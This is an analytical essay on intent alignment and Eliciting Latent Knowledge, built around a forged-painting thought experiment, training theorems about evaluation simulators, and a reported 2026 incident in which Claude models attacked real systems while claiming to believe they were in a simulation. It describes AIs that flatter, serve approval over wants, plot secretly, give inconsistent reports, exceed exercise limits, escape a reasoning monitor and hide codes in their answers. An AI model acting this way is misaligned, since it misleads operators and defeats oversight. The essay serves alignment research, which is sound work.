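Christiano wrote in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* that an aligned AI can make "moral or psychological errors". Confusing what H wants with what H would approve of seems clearly to be a psychological error. If so, premise 5 is false, and the AI behind the green status page is aligned but bad at its job.

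Dai had put a related question to Christiano before the 2018 post. Dai thought that with some types or severities of error about a person's values, we would no longer describe the AI as trying to do what that person wants, and asked which errors those were. Christiano had no formal definition, but he classified two cases. He considered an AI that creates suffering minds in its simulations, without noticing that this is wrong, to be aligned but morally mistaken. He considered an AI that secretly plots to kill everyone while it is too weak to do so openly to be misaligned, because it knows that people don't want this, which is why it keeps the plot secret. Both could end in catastrophe, so severity cannot be what separates them; the difference is that the second AI knowingly acts against what people want.

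A test along these lines is to ask what an assistant does on learning that someone has deceived H. Suppose H sends a painting to be cleaned, and the restorer keeps the original and returns a perfect copy. H hangs the copy and is delighted. A manages H's affairs, had no part in the fraud, and now finds out about it. Here are three assistants that might be in A's position, all of whom have served H faultlessly until today:

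- **The mistaken assistant** thought that the painting on the wall was the original. It now learns that H doesn't have what H wants, so it tells H or tries to get the original back.
- **The flatterer** understands perfectly well that H wants the original, but what it cares about is H's good opinion. H is pleased with the copy, so the flatterer keeps quiet.
- **The conflater** has a notion of "wants" that amounts to "would approve". It says in all sincerity that it tries to give H what H wants. H has looked at the wall and approves, so by the conflater's lights H has what H wants, and calling in an expert would only take it away. It keeps quiet too.

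Silence is not conclusive, however, because an assistant might believe that H, like some people, would rather be happy with a copy than miserable without the original. If H wouldn't, this assistant has made an ordinary mistake about H's preferences, and it is aligned on Christiano's definition. To distinguish it from the flatterer and the conflater, we have to also tell A that H would always rather know.

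| Assistant | Learns that the painting is a copy | Also learns that H would always rather know |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken about the painting | Tells H | Tells H |
| Mistaken about H's tastes | Keeps quiet | Tells H |
| Flatterer | Keeps quiet | Keeps quiet |
| Conflater | Keeps quiet | Keeps quiet |

The conflater takes the second piece of news to mean only that H would disapprove on finding out, so it has the same motive as Christiano's plotter to keep H from finding out. It knows every fact that the mistaken assistants would act on, but it acts on none of them. This seems a good reason to call it unaligned, however sincere it is.

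Even before any news arrives, the assistants also differ in what they would pay to find out what happened. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that the restorer swapped the painting. An expert could tell, and A could then recover the original if necessary. The outcome scores 1 if H ends up with the original and 0 if not, and the expert's fee subtracts 0.05. An assistant that cares about satisfaction expects 0.80 without the expert and 0.95 with one, so it calls the expert. An assistant that cares only about H's approval, scored the same way, expects 1 without the expert, because H is already content, and at most 0.95 with one. It would pay nothing for an examination, and if bad news would spoil H's mood, it would pay to prevent one.

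### Which word the AI has got wrong

Some mistranslations pass the test. Suppose A thinks that any perfect copy counts as "the painting", much as any copy of today's edition counts as "the newspaper". When H says, "I want the one my grandmother owned", A corrects itself. A was using its idea of "the painting" to do what H wants, so evidence about what H meant gives it a reason to change that idea. The same goes for "diamond" and "backup". An AI with the right aim can mistranslate any of these words and be no worse than the assistant with the apples.

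"What H wants" plays a different role, because A uses it as the standard for correcting its other translations. If A uses "what H would approve of" as that standard instead, H can point out the difference, and A may agree about what the English word means but still act as before. The correction informs A without giving it a reason, by the standard it is using, to act differently.

An AI that holds "would approve" only as a working theory of "wants" is an exception. A child who thinks that whales are fish is still talking about whales, and drops the theory when someone explains. Similarly, an AI could aim at whatever people mean by "wants", believe for now that this is approval, and change its mind on hearing about the painting. What H knows also matters. The trouble comes from approval based on whatever evidence H happens to have, and an AI that aims at what H would approve of *if H knew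 what A knows* would not be satisfied with the copy.

So premise 5 is too strong. An AI that ranks plans by predicted judgement may be making an honest mistake. It is not aligned if it would keep ranking them that way after learning that H's judgement no longer matched what H wanted. Rohin Shah, who defended Christiano's definition in the comments on the 2018 post, reached a similar verdict on a related case. Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, asked whether an AI is aligned but wrong about what a person wants if it infers the person's goals from behaviour, makes bad assumptions about how people behave, and ends up with an entirely wrong goal. Shah said that the AI was not aligned as Kosoy described it, though he could see that the line was fuzzy. The painting test suggests the reason is that, once such an AI has settled on the inferred goal, it no longer treats the person's protests as evidence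 about what to aim for.

In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023), Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues against the hope that this problem will disappear as AIs get better at understanding people. He describes two AIs that both tell people jokes and buy them flowers during training. The first, once it is more capable, puts every human in a separate cell and drugs them with opiates, because it was pursuing a concept of happiness that matched ours only in ordinary cases. The second never pursued happiness. It had several other goals, such as getting energy and memory, which happened to balance in a way that pleased people during training, and it later spends most of its resources on those goals.

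Soares expects any AI powerful enough to do this to understand that drugged prisoners are not what people mean by "happy". He noted that GPT-4 could already explain it. But an AI can understand the concept without pursuing it. Designers could reward an AI for making people happy and separately teach it what people mean by happiness, and the AI could still pursue a different concept that it learned from the rewards. One commenter doubted that the two AIs differ in kind, since each got a wrong goal. That may be right, but it doesn't affect premise 5, because neither AI would change course if it learned what people meant. The first AI is much like the conflater, and a better understanding of H would only help it predict what H will approve of.

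### Translating, being moved and reporting

Premise 6 brings in ELK. To pose that problem, Christiano and colleagues start from a model trained for some task and ask for a modified version that can also answer questions in natural language. The modified version must do the original task about as well and run in about the same time, and training it must not take much more computation. When someone asks it a question, it must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another answer. This last requirement concerns only what the model reports to people, but an assistant can serve H without reporting anything, for example by quietly getting the painting back.

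Premise 6 runs together three things that A might do. It might be able to translate, so that something in it tracks whether H has the original. It might be moved by the translation, so that its choice of plan depends on the result. And it might report the translation, by telling H the result in words. These can come apart:

| System | Can translate | Is moved by the translation | Reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
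| The flatterer | Yes | No | No |
| SmartVault with an honest reporter | Yes | No | Yes |
| A vault AI that guards the real diamond but has no way to answer questions | Yes | Yes | No |

The second row is what ELK aims for. The part of the vault's AI that searches for plans still seeks high ratings, and no part of the AI is trying to do what the owner wants. The owner is safe only because the raters are told "no" when they ask whether the diamond is still there. In the third row, the AI does try to do what the owner wants but cannot tell anyone what it is doing.

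Christiano and colleagues ask for reports because people do the choosing in the designs they have in mind. Their example is an imaginary AI called Cakey, which is trained to bake delicious cakes and becomes so capable that it seizes power and forces everyone to give its cakes top marks forever. To avoid this, they would try to extract the skills and knowledge that Cakey would have acquired, without training Cakey itself. People with AI assistance would use that knowledge to score possible futures, and the designers would train a new AI on those scores. To tell whether the people in a predicted future are alive, the scorers need Cakey's knowledge in human terms. If A did the scoring itself, with the right mapping inside it, nobody would need the reports.

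Premise 6 is therefore false as stated, because A can serve H without reporting anything. But A still has to acquire the right mapping, and premise 4 applies whether A uses that mapping to produce a sentence or a plan. If A gives no reports, it also can't be checked by the method Christiano and colleagues suggest, which is to compare a reporter's answers across nearly identical situations. A reporter that mentions tampering only where a human could have spotted it is probably a human simulator.

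A weaker version of premise 6 survives: any method that produces an AI that serves H must make the AI use a mapping that tracks the facts, which is also the central difficulty in training an honest reporter. Serving H requires less than ELK in some respects. A guard has to know whether the diamond is in the room, but need not answer every other question that would be meaningful to the owner. Serving H also requires something more, because the AI has to act on what it knows. It is hard to say how much of ELK the shared part makes up. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether finding the correspondence between an AI's concepts and a human's made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. They expected much of the rest to come from models that contain learning or goal-directed processes of their own.

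### What an aligned AI would say if asked

There is also an argument in the other direction, that aligning an AI would solve ELK. Suppose that A is a capable AI that does try to do what H wants. H wants the truth about the painting and asks, "Is this the original?" A knows that it isn't, knows that H wants to know, and is trying to do what H wants, so it says no. H could get honest answers about the diamond or the backup in the same way, without anyone setting out to train a reporter.

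Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction. If any method of solving one problem would also solve another, the first problem cannot be the easier of the two. So if the argument works, no one can find an easy way to align capable AIs while ELK remains hard. It does depend on some conditions:

- **H has to want the truth.** An honest reporter gives it regardless. An aligned AI might keep a surprise party secret, if H would want it to.
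- **A has to know that H wants the truth.** An aligned AI that thought H preferred comfort would say that the painting was fine. It would be aligned, as the assistant with the apples is, and would still fail ELK by giving an answer it knew to be worse. This is easy to put right, because H knows what H wants here and can say so.
- **A has to be able to put what it knows into H's words.** The vault AI with no way to answer questions cannot, however well it serves.
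- **The method has to be affordable.** ELK asks for an honest model at about the cost of the original one. A method that aligned an AI with a hundred times the computation would not solve ELK in this sense.

The first two conditions are mild, since H can usually meet them by saying, "I want you to tell me the truth, even if I won't like it." The third holds for any AI that people talk to. The fourth is a real restriction, but an alignment method that failed it would have trouble in practice anyway.

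ELK still might not have to come first. A training method might give an AI the right aim and leave it to work out what H means by "diamond" and "painting", since an AI with that aim would try to get those right. The AI would then give honest answers because it was already aligned. But the method would still have to get "what H wants" right at the start, and the conflater shows how it could fail at this while everything looked fine in training.

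Honest answers need not be true, either. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value that the AI considers most probable. If A had concluded that the copy was the original, "yes" would be an honest answer. It would satisfy ELK even if A had reached that conclusion by ignoring all the evidence against it.

### Real systems taken for simulated ones

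A real case has raised the question of whether an AI's false belief excuses what it did. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

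Anthropic had described three of the incidents on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It then considered them closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. On that account, the incidents look like honest mistakes, because the models thought they were carrying out the attack on a pretend company that the people running the exercise wanted.

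By September Anthropic no longer accepted this account, which relied on the models' written reasoning. The company decided that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now judged the behaviour misaligned in two ways. The models' reasoning was biased, because they read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they were reckless, because they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

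Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. The investigators showed fresh copies of the same model the outputs it had received, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs in about 1% of its steps.

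The investigators then ran something close to the painting test, editing the record to make it clearer that the systems were real and letting the model continue from there. At one point, this raised the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. When they instead told the model outright that it was dealing with a live system on the public internet, it gave up its original route every time, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

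Mythos 5 does not plainly fit the flatterer or the conflater, because it mostly stopped when the truth was unambiguous. But it did not behave like the mistaken assistant either, because it never tested systematically whether its surroundings were real. An assistant that wants to avoid harming real companies, and thinks there is a fair chance that it is about to, checks before going further, just as A calls in the expert at a 20% chance of forgery. In some follow-up tests, the investigators asked the model why it was continuing after it had admitted some chance of real harm. It went back to insisting that everything was simulated in 56% of these cases, and stopped or scaled down in only 7%.

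The other models' cases were different. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it. When the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. That looks more like a careless mistake about what its operators wanted. An internal research model did test whether its surroundings were real, and wrongly concluded it was on a replica of the whole internet. It stopped as soon as it realised its error, but when the investigators reran it from earlier points, it usually carried on.

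Anthropic also defines "misaligned" slightly differently from Christiano. It counts recklessness towards outsiders as misalignment, while Christiano asks only whether the AI was trying to do what its operator wanted. The people running the exercise did not want real break-ins, so the two verdicts probably agree here. But on Christiano's definition, a sincere and reasonable belief in the simulation would have excused the models, so the case against Mythos 5 depends on its belief having been unreasonable, or perhaps insincere. The investigators found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, though it gave contradictory answers to follow-up questions, so at least one of them was not an honest report of what it believed. It admitted possible harm more often when told that its operators would not read the answer (27% of the time, against 13%). The model may also have continued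 partly because it was already under way. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped it 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before the next step, but only 40% if it came three steps earlier.

To tell whether the mistake was honest, Anthropic needed to know what the model had believed, and ELK is meant to reveal such beliefs. An AI can be aligned without reporting its beliefs, but outsiders then have much less evidence of whether it is. A model's written reasoning is a poor substitute for knowing what it believes. Anthropic tried out a new monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, but it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated.

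## Whether feedback can teach an AI to serve wants and not judgements

The flatterer and the conflater served H faultlessly until the restorer swapped the painting. If H had scored every assistant's work up to then, these two would have scored the same as one that cared about what H wanted. Friedl and colleagues prove that training by feedback has this problem quite generally, and their assumptions suggest where to look for a way round it.

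### A diagram of the training setup

Their proofs use causal influence diagrams. Such a diagram is a Bayes net with two extra kinds of node: decision nodes, which the AI sets, and utility nodes, which score the result. An arrow into a decision node means that the AI has that information when it decides. Suppose A has to answer the question "Is the backup restorable?" and H marks the answers. The diagram might look like this:

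| Node | Kind | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| Y: whether the backup is restorable | Chance | – |
| L: the disk's logs | Chance | Y |
| P: the status page | Chance | Y |
| D: A's answer | Decision | L and P |
| E: what H thinks the right answer is | Chance | P |
| U: 1 if D matches E, otherwise 0 | Utility | D and E |

H cannot reward an answer for matching a fact that H cannot see, so no arrow runs from Y to U. The backup affects which answer H counts as right only through the status page.

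A distributional shift is a change in how some nodes depend on the nodes that feed them. For example, if the page jams at green, P stops depending on Y and the rest of the diagram stays the same. A policy is a rule for choosing D from L and P. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a function that gives a policy for every possible shift, so the definition covers what an AI would do in situations nobody has tried. An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if the policy it gives for each one is the best available.

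### Two goals with the same best behaviour

Their Lemma 1 concerns an intended goal and a rival goal. It has three conditions:

1. In every training distribution, the two goals have exactly the same best policies.
2. In some other distribution, every policy that is best for the rival goal does very badly by the intended one.
3. The training strategy may output any agent that is robustly capable, by the intended goal, on the training distributions.

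If all three conditions hold, the strategy may output an agent that always does what is best for the rival goal. By condition 1, such an agent also does what is best for the intended goal throughout training, so by condition 3 the strategy may output it. By condition 2, it does very badly somewhere else.

Theorem 5.2 applies this to honesty. The intended goal is to give the answer that is most probably true, and the rival goal is to give the answer that the evaluator believes. The two goals have the same best policies in training if the evaluator makes no mistakes there. But if the evaluator makes mistakes in even one distribution outside the training set, the strategy may output an agent that reports the evaluator's opinion, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator. It generalises the human simulator, since the evaluator could also be a program or a person helped by one.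 In their example, an engineer correctly labels pieces of code as right or wrong, and the AI is later given code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

As Friedl and colleagues point out, ELK requires training to shape the AI's goals, so that it answers honestly later, when nobody rewards it for doing so. This makes it hard to apply to ELK the rewards economists use to make people reveal what they know. In a Vickrey auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so everyone does best to bid what the object is worth to them. This works on bidders whose goals are already fixed, and only because the winner actually gets the object at that price.

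### When the evaluator is wrong during training

Theorem 5.2 only establishes what *may* happen. Under Theorem 5.1, which is stronger, *every* robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's opinion, given what the agent can see, differs from its best guess about the truth.

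An example with invented numbers shows what "learnable" excludes. Suppose A sees from the logs that the encryption key is missing, which leaves a 10% chance that the backup is restorable. H looks only at the status page. When the page is green, as it is here, H thinks the right answer is "yes" 95% of the time. Answering "yes" earns A an average reward of 0.95 and answering "no" earns 0.05, so an optimal agent says "yes". Suppose instead that H checks properly but makes a random slip one time in ten. H then thinks the right answer is "yes" with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Answering "no" earns 0.82, so A does best by saying "no", which is what it believes. For yes-or-no questions, random slips never change the best answer as long as H is right more than half the time.

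Under the conditions of Theorem 5.1, a preference for honest agents cannot help, because the honest agent scores worse in training. But actual training need not reach the highest possible score. Christiano and colleagues argue that a method that already favours honesty would tolerate some errors in the labels. If it needs only 10,000 examples, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 should be harmless, whereas a method that needs a billion error-free examples needs an error rate of around 1 in a billion. They suggest penalising only answers that a human is confident are wrong, and training a second AI to point out how the human might be mistaken. Designers could also recheck or discard the few examples with an unusually large influence on the reporter. Christiano and colleagues think these measures have a good chance of working, and they see the case with perfect labels as the more fundamental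 obstacle.

### What the theorems assume

Lemma 1 depends mainly on condition 3. Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either one. Every actual method has an inductive bias, a tendency to arrive at some rules sooner than others that fit the data equally well, rather than picking among them at random. So the result doesn't give the odds that training will produce an evaluation simulator. It does mean that developers who know only how an agent behaved in training cannot be certain that it is honest. They would also need to know something about their method's bias.

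Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers share the same variables, and that each question names one of them unambiguously, so there is no ontology mismatch. In Christiano's notation, the correspondence c is trivial, because A's variable "restorable" is H's variable "restorable". A may still give H's opinion as its answer. The choice between the two reporters therefore doesn't depend on ontology mismatch, though a mismatch could make the honest reporter harder to learn.

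Theorem 5.1 alone further requires that the agent's decision affect nothing except its score. To show that the agent believes something other than what it says, Friedl and colleagues use a version of an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that has this requirement. Under that theorem, an agent that does well under enough different shifts must have learned nearly the true causal model. The requirement is reasonable when the decision is an answer to a question, but a plan for H's backups does not meet it, because the plan also changes what H sees.

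### From answers to motives

Lemma 1 holds for goals of any kind, so it also covers an AI that acts. In the earlier example of the three backup plans, suppose satisfaction is the intended goal and judgement is the rival. If training offers only the full backup and the cheap one, both goals favour the full backup, which meets condition 1. Once the page that always shows green is available, an agent that pursues judgement chooses it and H almost certainly has no working backup, which meets condition 2. An indifferent training strategy may therefore produce an AI that serves H's judgement and behaves perfectly until that page is available.

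Training rewarded the AI only according to H's verdicts, so strictly speaking, an AI that serves H's wants instead of H's judgements departs from its training. The AI could also learn to serve something other than wants or judgements. The second of Soares's two AIs, which pleased people while pursuing energy and memory, also meets the conditions.

The behavioural half of Theorem 5.1 also applies to plans, and it requires no assumption about what the decision affects. Suppose the green page is available during training and H, not knowing what lies behind it, approves of it 99% of the time. An agent that earns the best possible score must choose the green page, whatever the agent believes about the backup.

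Trainers could respond by swapping the painting for a forgery themselves, seeing whether the assistant tells H, and marking it down if it keeps quiet. This would weed out an assistant that cares only about H's opinion at the time, but not one that cares about H's opinion *after the trainers have revealed everything they know*. That assistant would keep quiet about a forgery that the trainers had missed. More tests like this reduce the number of rival goals that fit the feedback, but by Theorem 5.2, a rival remains as long as there is some situation in which the evaluators would be mistaken.

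### Penalties on the human simulator

If behaviour in training cannot show whether a reporter is a human simulator or a direct translator, designers might look at how it computes its answers. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a penalty to the loss, designed to be larger for the human simulator. With perfect labels, the two reporters' losses differ only in this penalty, so even a small difference would give the direct translator the lower loss.

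One candidate is to penalize complexity, for instance by stopping training early or keeping the network's weights small. The human simulator has to contain the human model of the world, with all its concepts and the relationships between them. The direct translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor's model. Designers could increase this difference in complexity by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is. The translator would then need to find only a few concepts, while the simulator would still need nearly all of the human model.

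The counterexample is a very large predictor. The size of the human model doesn't depend on the predictor, so the complexity of the human simulator is fixed, whereas the complexity of translation can keep rising. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. If the predictor represents the room as rigid bodies, the rule for finding people may be fairly short. The rule gets longer if the predictor uses molecules, then atoms, then fields. At some point it becomes longer than the whole human model. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example isn't realistic and that the progression could not go on forever, but they note that existing networks already look complicated enough inside for translation to be complex.

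The other candidate is a penalty on computation time. To answer even one question, the human simulator must compute what a human would infer from the video, while the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred. A large predictor is again a problem, since finding the answer among 10¹³ nodes may be slow. But this time the human simulator's computation time isn't obviously fixed, because inference can be extremely hard. The translator reuses the predictor's inferences, so its advantage might grow with the predictor.

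The counterexample here is a training set in which human inference is easy. The simulator then does a fixed amount of work per question, and with a large enough predictor, translation is slower than simulation. Christiano and colleagues considered adding harder questions to the training set. Some hard questions wouldn't help, since both reporters might fail to decode an encrypted message, for example. But the researchers could not rule out that well-chosen questions would give the translator a lasting advantage, and they found this approach more hopeful than earlier ones.

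"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also discusses penalising a reporter for how much of the predictor's work it relies on. If the predictor works out events in order, the translator can answer as soon as the thief takes the diamond, while the simulator has to wait for the finished video. But suppose a thief first rigs the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, the human is certain to believe that the diamond is safe, but whether the thief will take it is still undecided. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either what the human will believe or what happens to the diamond will therefore answer sooner than the translator, and it will say that the diamond is safe.

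In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in all. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample that ARC had published. ARC then found new counterexamples to the winners as well. Four of the ideas illustrate the pattern:

| Proposal | Case in which it fails |
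|---|---|
| Penalise a reporter whose workings would help someone predict human behaviour | A human simulator so scrambled that nobody can reuse its parts |
| Reward a reporter whose answers are useful to another AI | A reporter that hides a code in its answers about things no human can check, such as events on the dark side of the Moon |
| Require similar answers in similar situations | A predictor that stores its model as sentences, where adding the word "not" is a tiny change to the store and a big change in the world |
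| Start with a simple predictor and an honest reporter, then strengthen both in small steps | A predictor that brings in a second, quite different way of predicting, for which a human simulator is the cheaper addition |

The last proposal is close to a common hope among machine-learning researchers, that an AI which is honest early on will stay honest because staying honest takes only small changes.

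Another proposal, which bears on the idealised wants in Christiano's definition, is to collect judgements from a series of better and better evaluators, such as people given more time to investigate, and hope that the AI extrapolates to the truth. The Alignment Research Center objects that the AI might instead learn to imitate an evaluator somewhat better than any in the series, who could still miss some kinds of tampering. An assistant that learned its operator's wants in this way might serve the judgements H would reach after a year's reflection, which could still be mistaken.

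These counterexamples are weaker evidence than a proof. Most of them assume that the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator, and nobody knows how often that is true of real systems. Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was no longer clear whether the problem had a fundamental difficulty or only a series of technical ones. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

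### An assistant already has a model of its operator

Christiano and colleagues observe that the human simulator may not need the separate model of a human assumed so far, because a good predictor must already model human behaviour and the reporter could reuse that part of it. This reuse seems almost inevitable to them if designers train the predictor and reporter together. They set the case aside because they think the reporter could still simulate humans on its own even if designers blocked reuse.

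The human simulator problem was posed for reporters, but it seems worse for an assistant. A vault's predictor might need only a rough model of people. An assistant that tries to do what H wants has to understand H's instructions, guess what H left unsaid, and judge when a question would annoy H. This requires a good model of H, which can also predict what H will approve of. The assistant therefore has little more to learn to become a human simulator.

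Suppose, using invented numbers, that it takes 1,000 units to describe a model of H and 200 to describe the translation from A's concepts to H's. If the reporter has to build its own model of H to simulate H's verdict, a complexity penalty favours the translator. If A already has a model of H, simulating only requires finding the prediction of H's verdict and reading it out, which might take 5 units. The same penalty then favours the simulator by 195 units. A penalty on computation time would have the same effect if A works out H's reaction to each plan anyway.

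The translator may also become easier to learn, because A needs some link between H's words and its own variables to follow instructions at all. Christiano and colleagues were quite sceptical that the presence of humans in the predictor's model could make ELK easier. For an assistant, it is at least an open question which of the two becomes easier to learn by the larger margin.

### Working back from mistaken judgements

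One could use A's model of H's mistakes instead of trying to stop A from forming it. Lang and Forré propose that if A knows what H *believed* when giving a rating, it can attribute the rating to that belief and not to what happened. Their motivating case comes from an early experiment in which evaluators watched a simulated robot hand on video and sometimes praised it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. If we know the evaluators thought the hand had grasped the ball, their praise is good evidence that they want the ball grasped.

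They call the full description of such an evaluator a human belief model. It consists of the features, the ontology map λ that gives their true strengths, the feature belief function ε that gives the strengths H believes they have, and the set of weights H could conceivably have. H's feedback reveals judgement, the weighted sum of the εs, and the aim is to recover satisfaction, the weighted sum of the λs.

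Here is a small case with two features, whether the backup is restorable and whether the status page is clear. H values them at 10 and 1, but A does not know this. H rates two results:

| Result | What is so (restorable, clear page) | What H believes | H's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green page with nothing behind it | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 11 |
| Working backup with a messy page | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 10 |

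Here r₁ is the weight on restorability and r₂ is the weight on a clear page. If A assumes the ratings reflect the facts, it gets r₂ = 11 from the top row and r₁ = 10 from the bottom row. It concludes that H likes a clear page even more than a restorable backup, and would give H the empty green page again. If A assumes the ratings reflect what H believes, it gets r₁ + r₂ = 11 and r₁ = 10, so r₂ = 1. It can then use the facts to score the empty green page 1 and the working backup 10, as H would if H knew all the facts. A has learned what H wants even though one of the two ratings was badly wrong.

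This would fail if H had believed (1, 1) both times. A would then know only that r₁ + r₂ = 11, which fits weights of 10 and 1 but also 1 and 10. Lang and Forré call what remains open the ambiguity, and characterise it exactly. Let d be a change in the weights that alters none of H's ratings:

Σᵢ εᵢ(ω) · dᵢ = 0 for every observation ω that H rates

Such a change, d, alters satisfaction by Σᵢ λᵢ(s) · dᵢ, and the ambiguity is the set of these effects. If H believed (1, 1) both times, d could be (−9, 9), which changes the empty green page's score from 1 to 10. There is no ambiguity if every d that leaves the ratings unchanged also leaves satisfaction unchanged, in which case Lang and Forré call the belief model complete.

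Completeness holds if the true features of every possible course of events are a weighted sum of features that H believed in on some occasion. In the table, (0, 1) = (1, 1) − (1, 0), so the empty green page's true score is H's rating of the top row minus H's rating of the bottom row, 11 − 10 = 1. Any bad feature that can occur must be one that H sometimes believes to be present, but H doesn't have to see through every trick.

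Knowing something about H's weights in advance can also make a model complete. If A knew that H does not value clear pages in themselves, one rating would be enough to determine r₁. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a hand moves on a two-by-two grid, and the evaluator wants it to press a button. The evaluator watches from below and cannot tell the upper row from the lower one. The feedback therefore cannot reveal whether the evaluator likes a press in one position and dislikes it equally in the mirrored position, because the two values cancel out. A model in which mirrored positions have the same value removes this ambiguity.

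### Using the AI's features in place of H's

Nobody has a list of H's features, let alone a formula for λ or ε. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a different belief model can stand in for the true one. They say a model *covers* the true one if, for any weights H might have, it has some weights that give exactly the same satisfaction and judgement. If a covering model is also complete, any weights that reproduce H's ratings will give the correct satisfaction.

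A covering model exists if there is a linear ontology translation, meaning that each of H's features is a weighted sum of the covering model's features and that the same sums turn the covering model's version of H's beliefs into H's actual beliefs. Suppose A has no feature for "restorable" but has one for the share of H's files restorable from disk 1 and another for the share restorable from disk 2. If the disks hold different files, "restorable" is the sum of the two shares, so H's weight of 10 on "restorable" becomes a weight of 10 on each share. A can find these weights by fitting H's ratings, without learning that the two shares together make up one of H's concepts.

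If A uses a covering model, it needs more varied ratings, because a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers. If H has only rated backups on disk 1, the ratings may determine how much H values restorability, but not A's weight on disk 2. A large language model has thousands of internal features, so H's ratings would have to vary in a great many ways.

Lang and Forré suggest using a large pretrained model's internal state for the features. One version of the model reads the full course of events and supplies λ. Another reads only what H sees and supplies ε. Designers fit weights to H's ratings using ε, then score plans using the same weights with λ. This avoids the problem in Theorem 5.1, where the AI is scored on its agreement with the evaluator. Here agreement with H is used only to find the weights, so A gains nothing by repeating H's mistakes.

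### Where the translation comes in

In the two-feature case, A had to know that the empty green page was really (0, 1) and that H took it for (1, 1). A has the direct translator if it knows the true features of a course of events in H's terms, and the human simulator if it knows what H takes those features to be. If A had both and the designers knew which was which, they could read off whether the backup was restorable without H's ratings. So Lang and Forré's basic method assumes the translation and uses it to learn what H wants.

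Covering weakens the assumption because the translation only has to exist and be linear, and nobody has to write it down. Lang and Forré support this weaker assumption with research that has found many human concepts represented as directions in language models' internal states. Some of this research uses sparse autoencoders, which map a model's internal state to features that people can interpret. For an exact translation, they assume a very capable model, because a model that cannot recognise a correct proof, for instance, cannot represent correctness.

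The other half of the assumption is that the version supplying ε shares H's blind spots, which Lang and Forré call the most speculative part of their proposal. This matters because a model that detects a trick that fooled H will conclude that H approved of the trick, as A did when it concluded that H loved clear pages. Lang and Forré offer three ways to get a version with H's blind spots. Designers could restrict themselves to cases where H's observations lack the necessary information, so that a cleverer reader would do no better than H. They could prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator, though Lang and Forré note that this may change what the model writes without changing its internal state. Or they could use an earlier, less capable stage of the same model.

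An assistant's model of H adds a difficulty that follows from the condition for completeness. Suppose one of A's internal features is a prediction of the score that H is about to give. The two rated results, as H believes them to be, then have the features (1, 1, 11) and (1, 0, 10), where the third number is the predicted score. Weights of 10, 1 and 0 reproduce H's ratings, but so do weights of 0, 0 and 1. The empty green page, as it really is, has the features (0, 1, 11). The weights that reflect H's wants give it a score of 1, and the weights that copy H's verdict give it 11. More ratings cannot distinguish the two sets of weights, because an accurate prediction of H's score will match every score H gives. Designers would have to find and remove the predicted-score feature, or rely on a training method that happens to favour the weights that reflect H's wants.

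## Whether "what the operator wants" has a counterpart in the AI's model

Lang and Forré's method works only if A's features can express what H cares about. This is fairly safe to assume for backups, since A can hardly look after a disk without keeping track of its contents. But an AI with Christiano's de dicto aim also needs something in its model that corresponds to *what H wants*, and it is less clear that a model of the world has to contain wants. If A's model contains no such thing, a direct translator has nothing to translate, and we get the human simulator by default.

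### Electrons, effort and values

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the concepts that describe the world efficiently depend mostly on the world, so different minds should end up with many of the same ones. Wentworth and Lorell give some evidence for this. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down what it could refer to before hearing it. Researchers have also had some success grafting parts of one neural network onto another, which suggests that different networks represent things in similar ways.

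In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to this hypothesis. If it fails badly, an AI cannot reliably follow instructions or "do what I mean", because nothing in its ontology faithfully represents what people mean. A faithful translation might be too long to fit in the system. If the hypothesis holds, most human concepts have fairly short translations, and it becomes possible for an AI to follow instructions or "do what I mean". Wentworth gave Yudkowsky about a 10–20% chance of being right.

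Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he expects some concepts to match much better than others. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects a worse match for concepts to do with actions, and the worst for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand". Easiness is not a property of the environment, and an AI that has no concept of effort might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. He considers human values and corrigibility heavily reflective.

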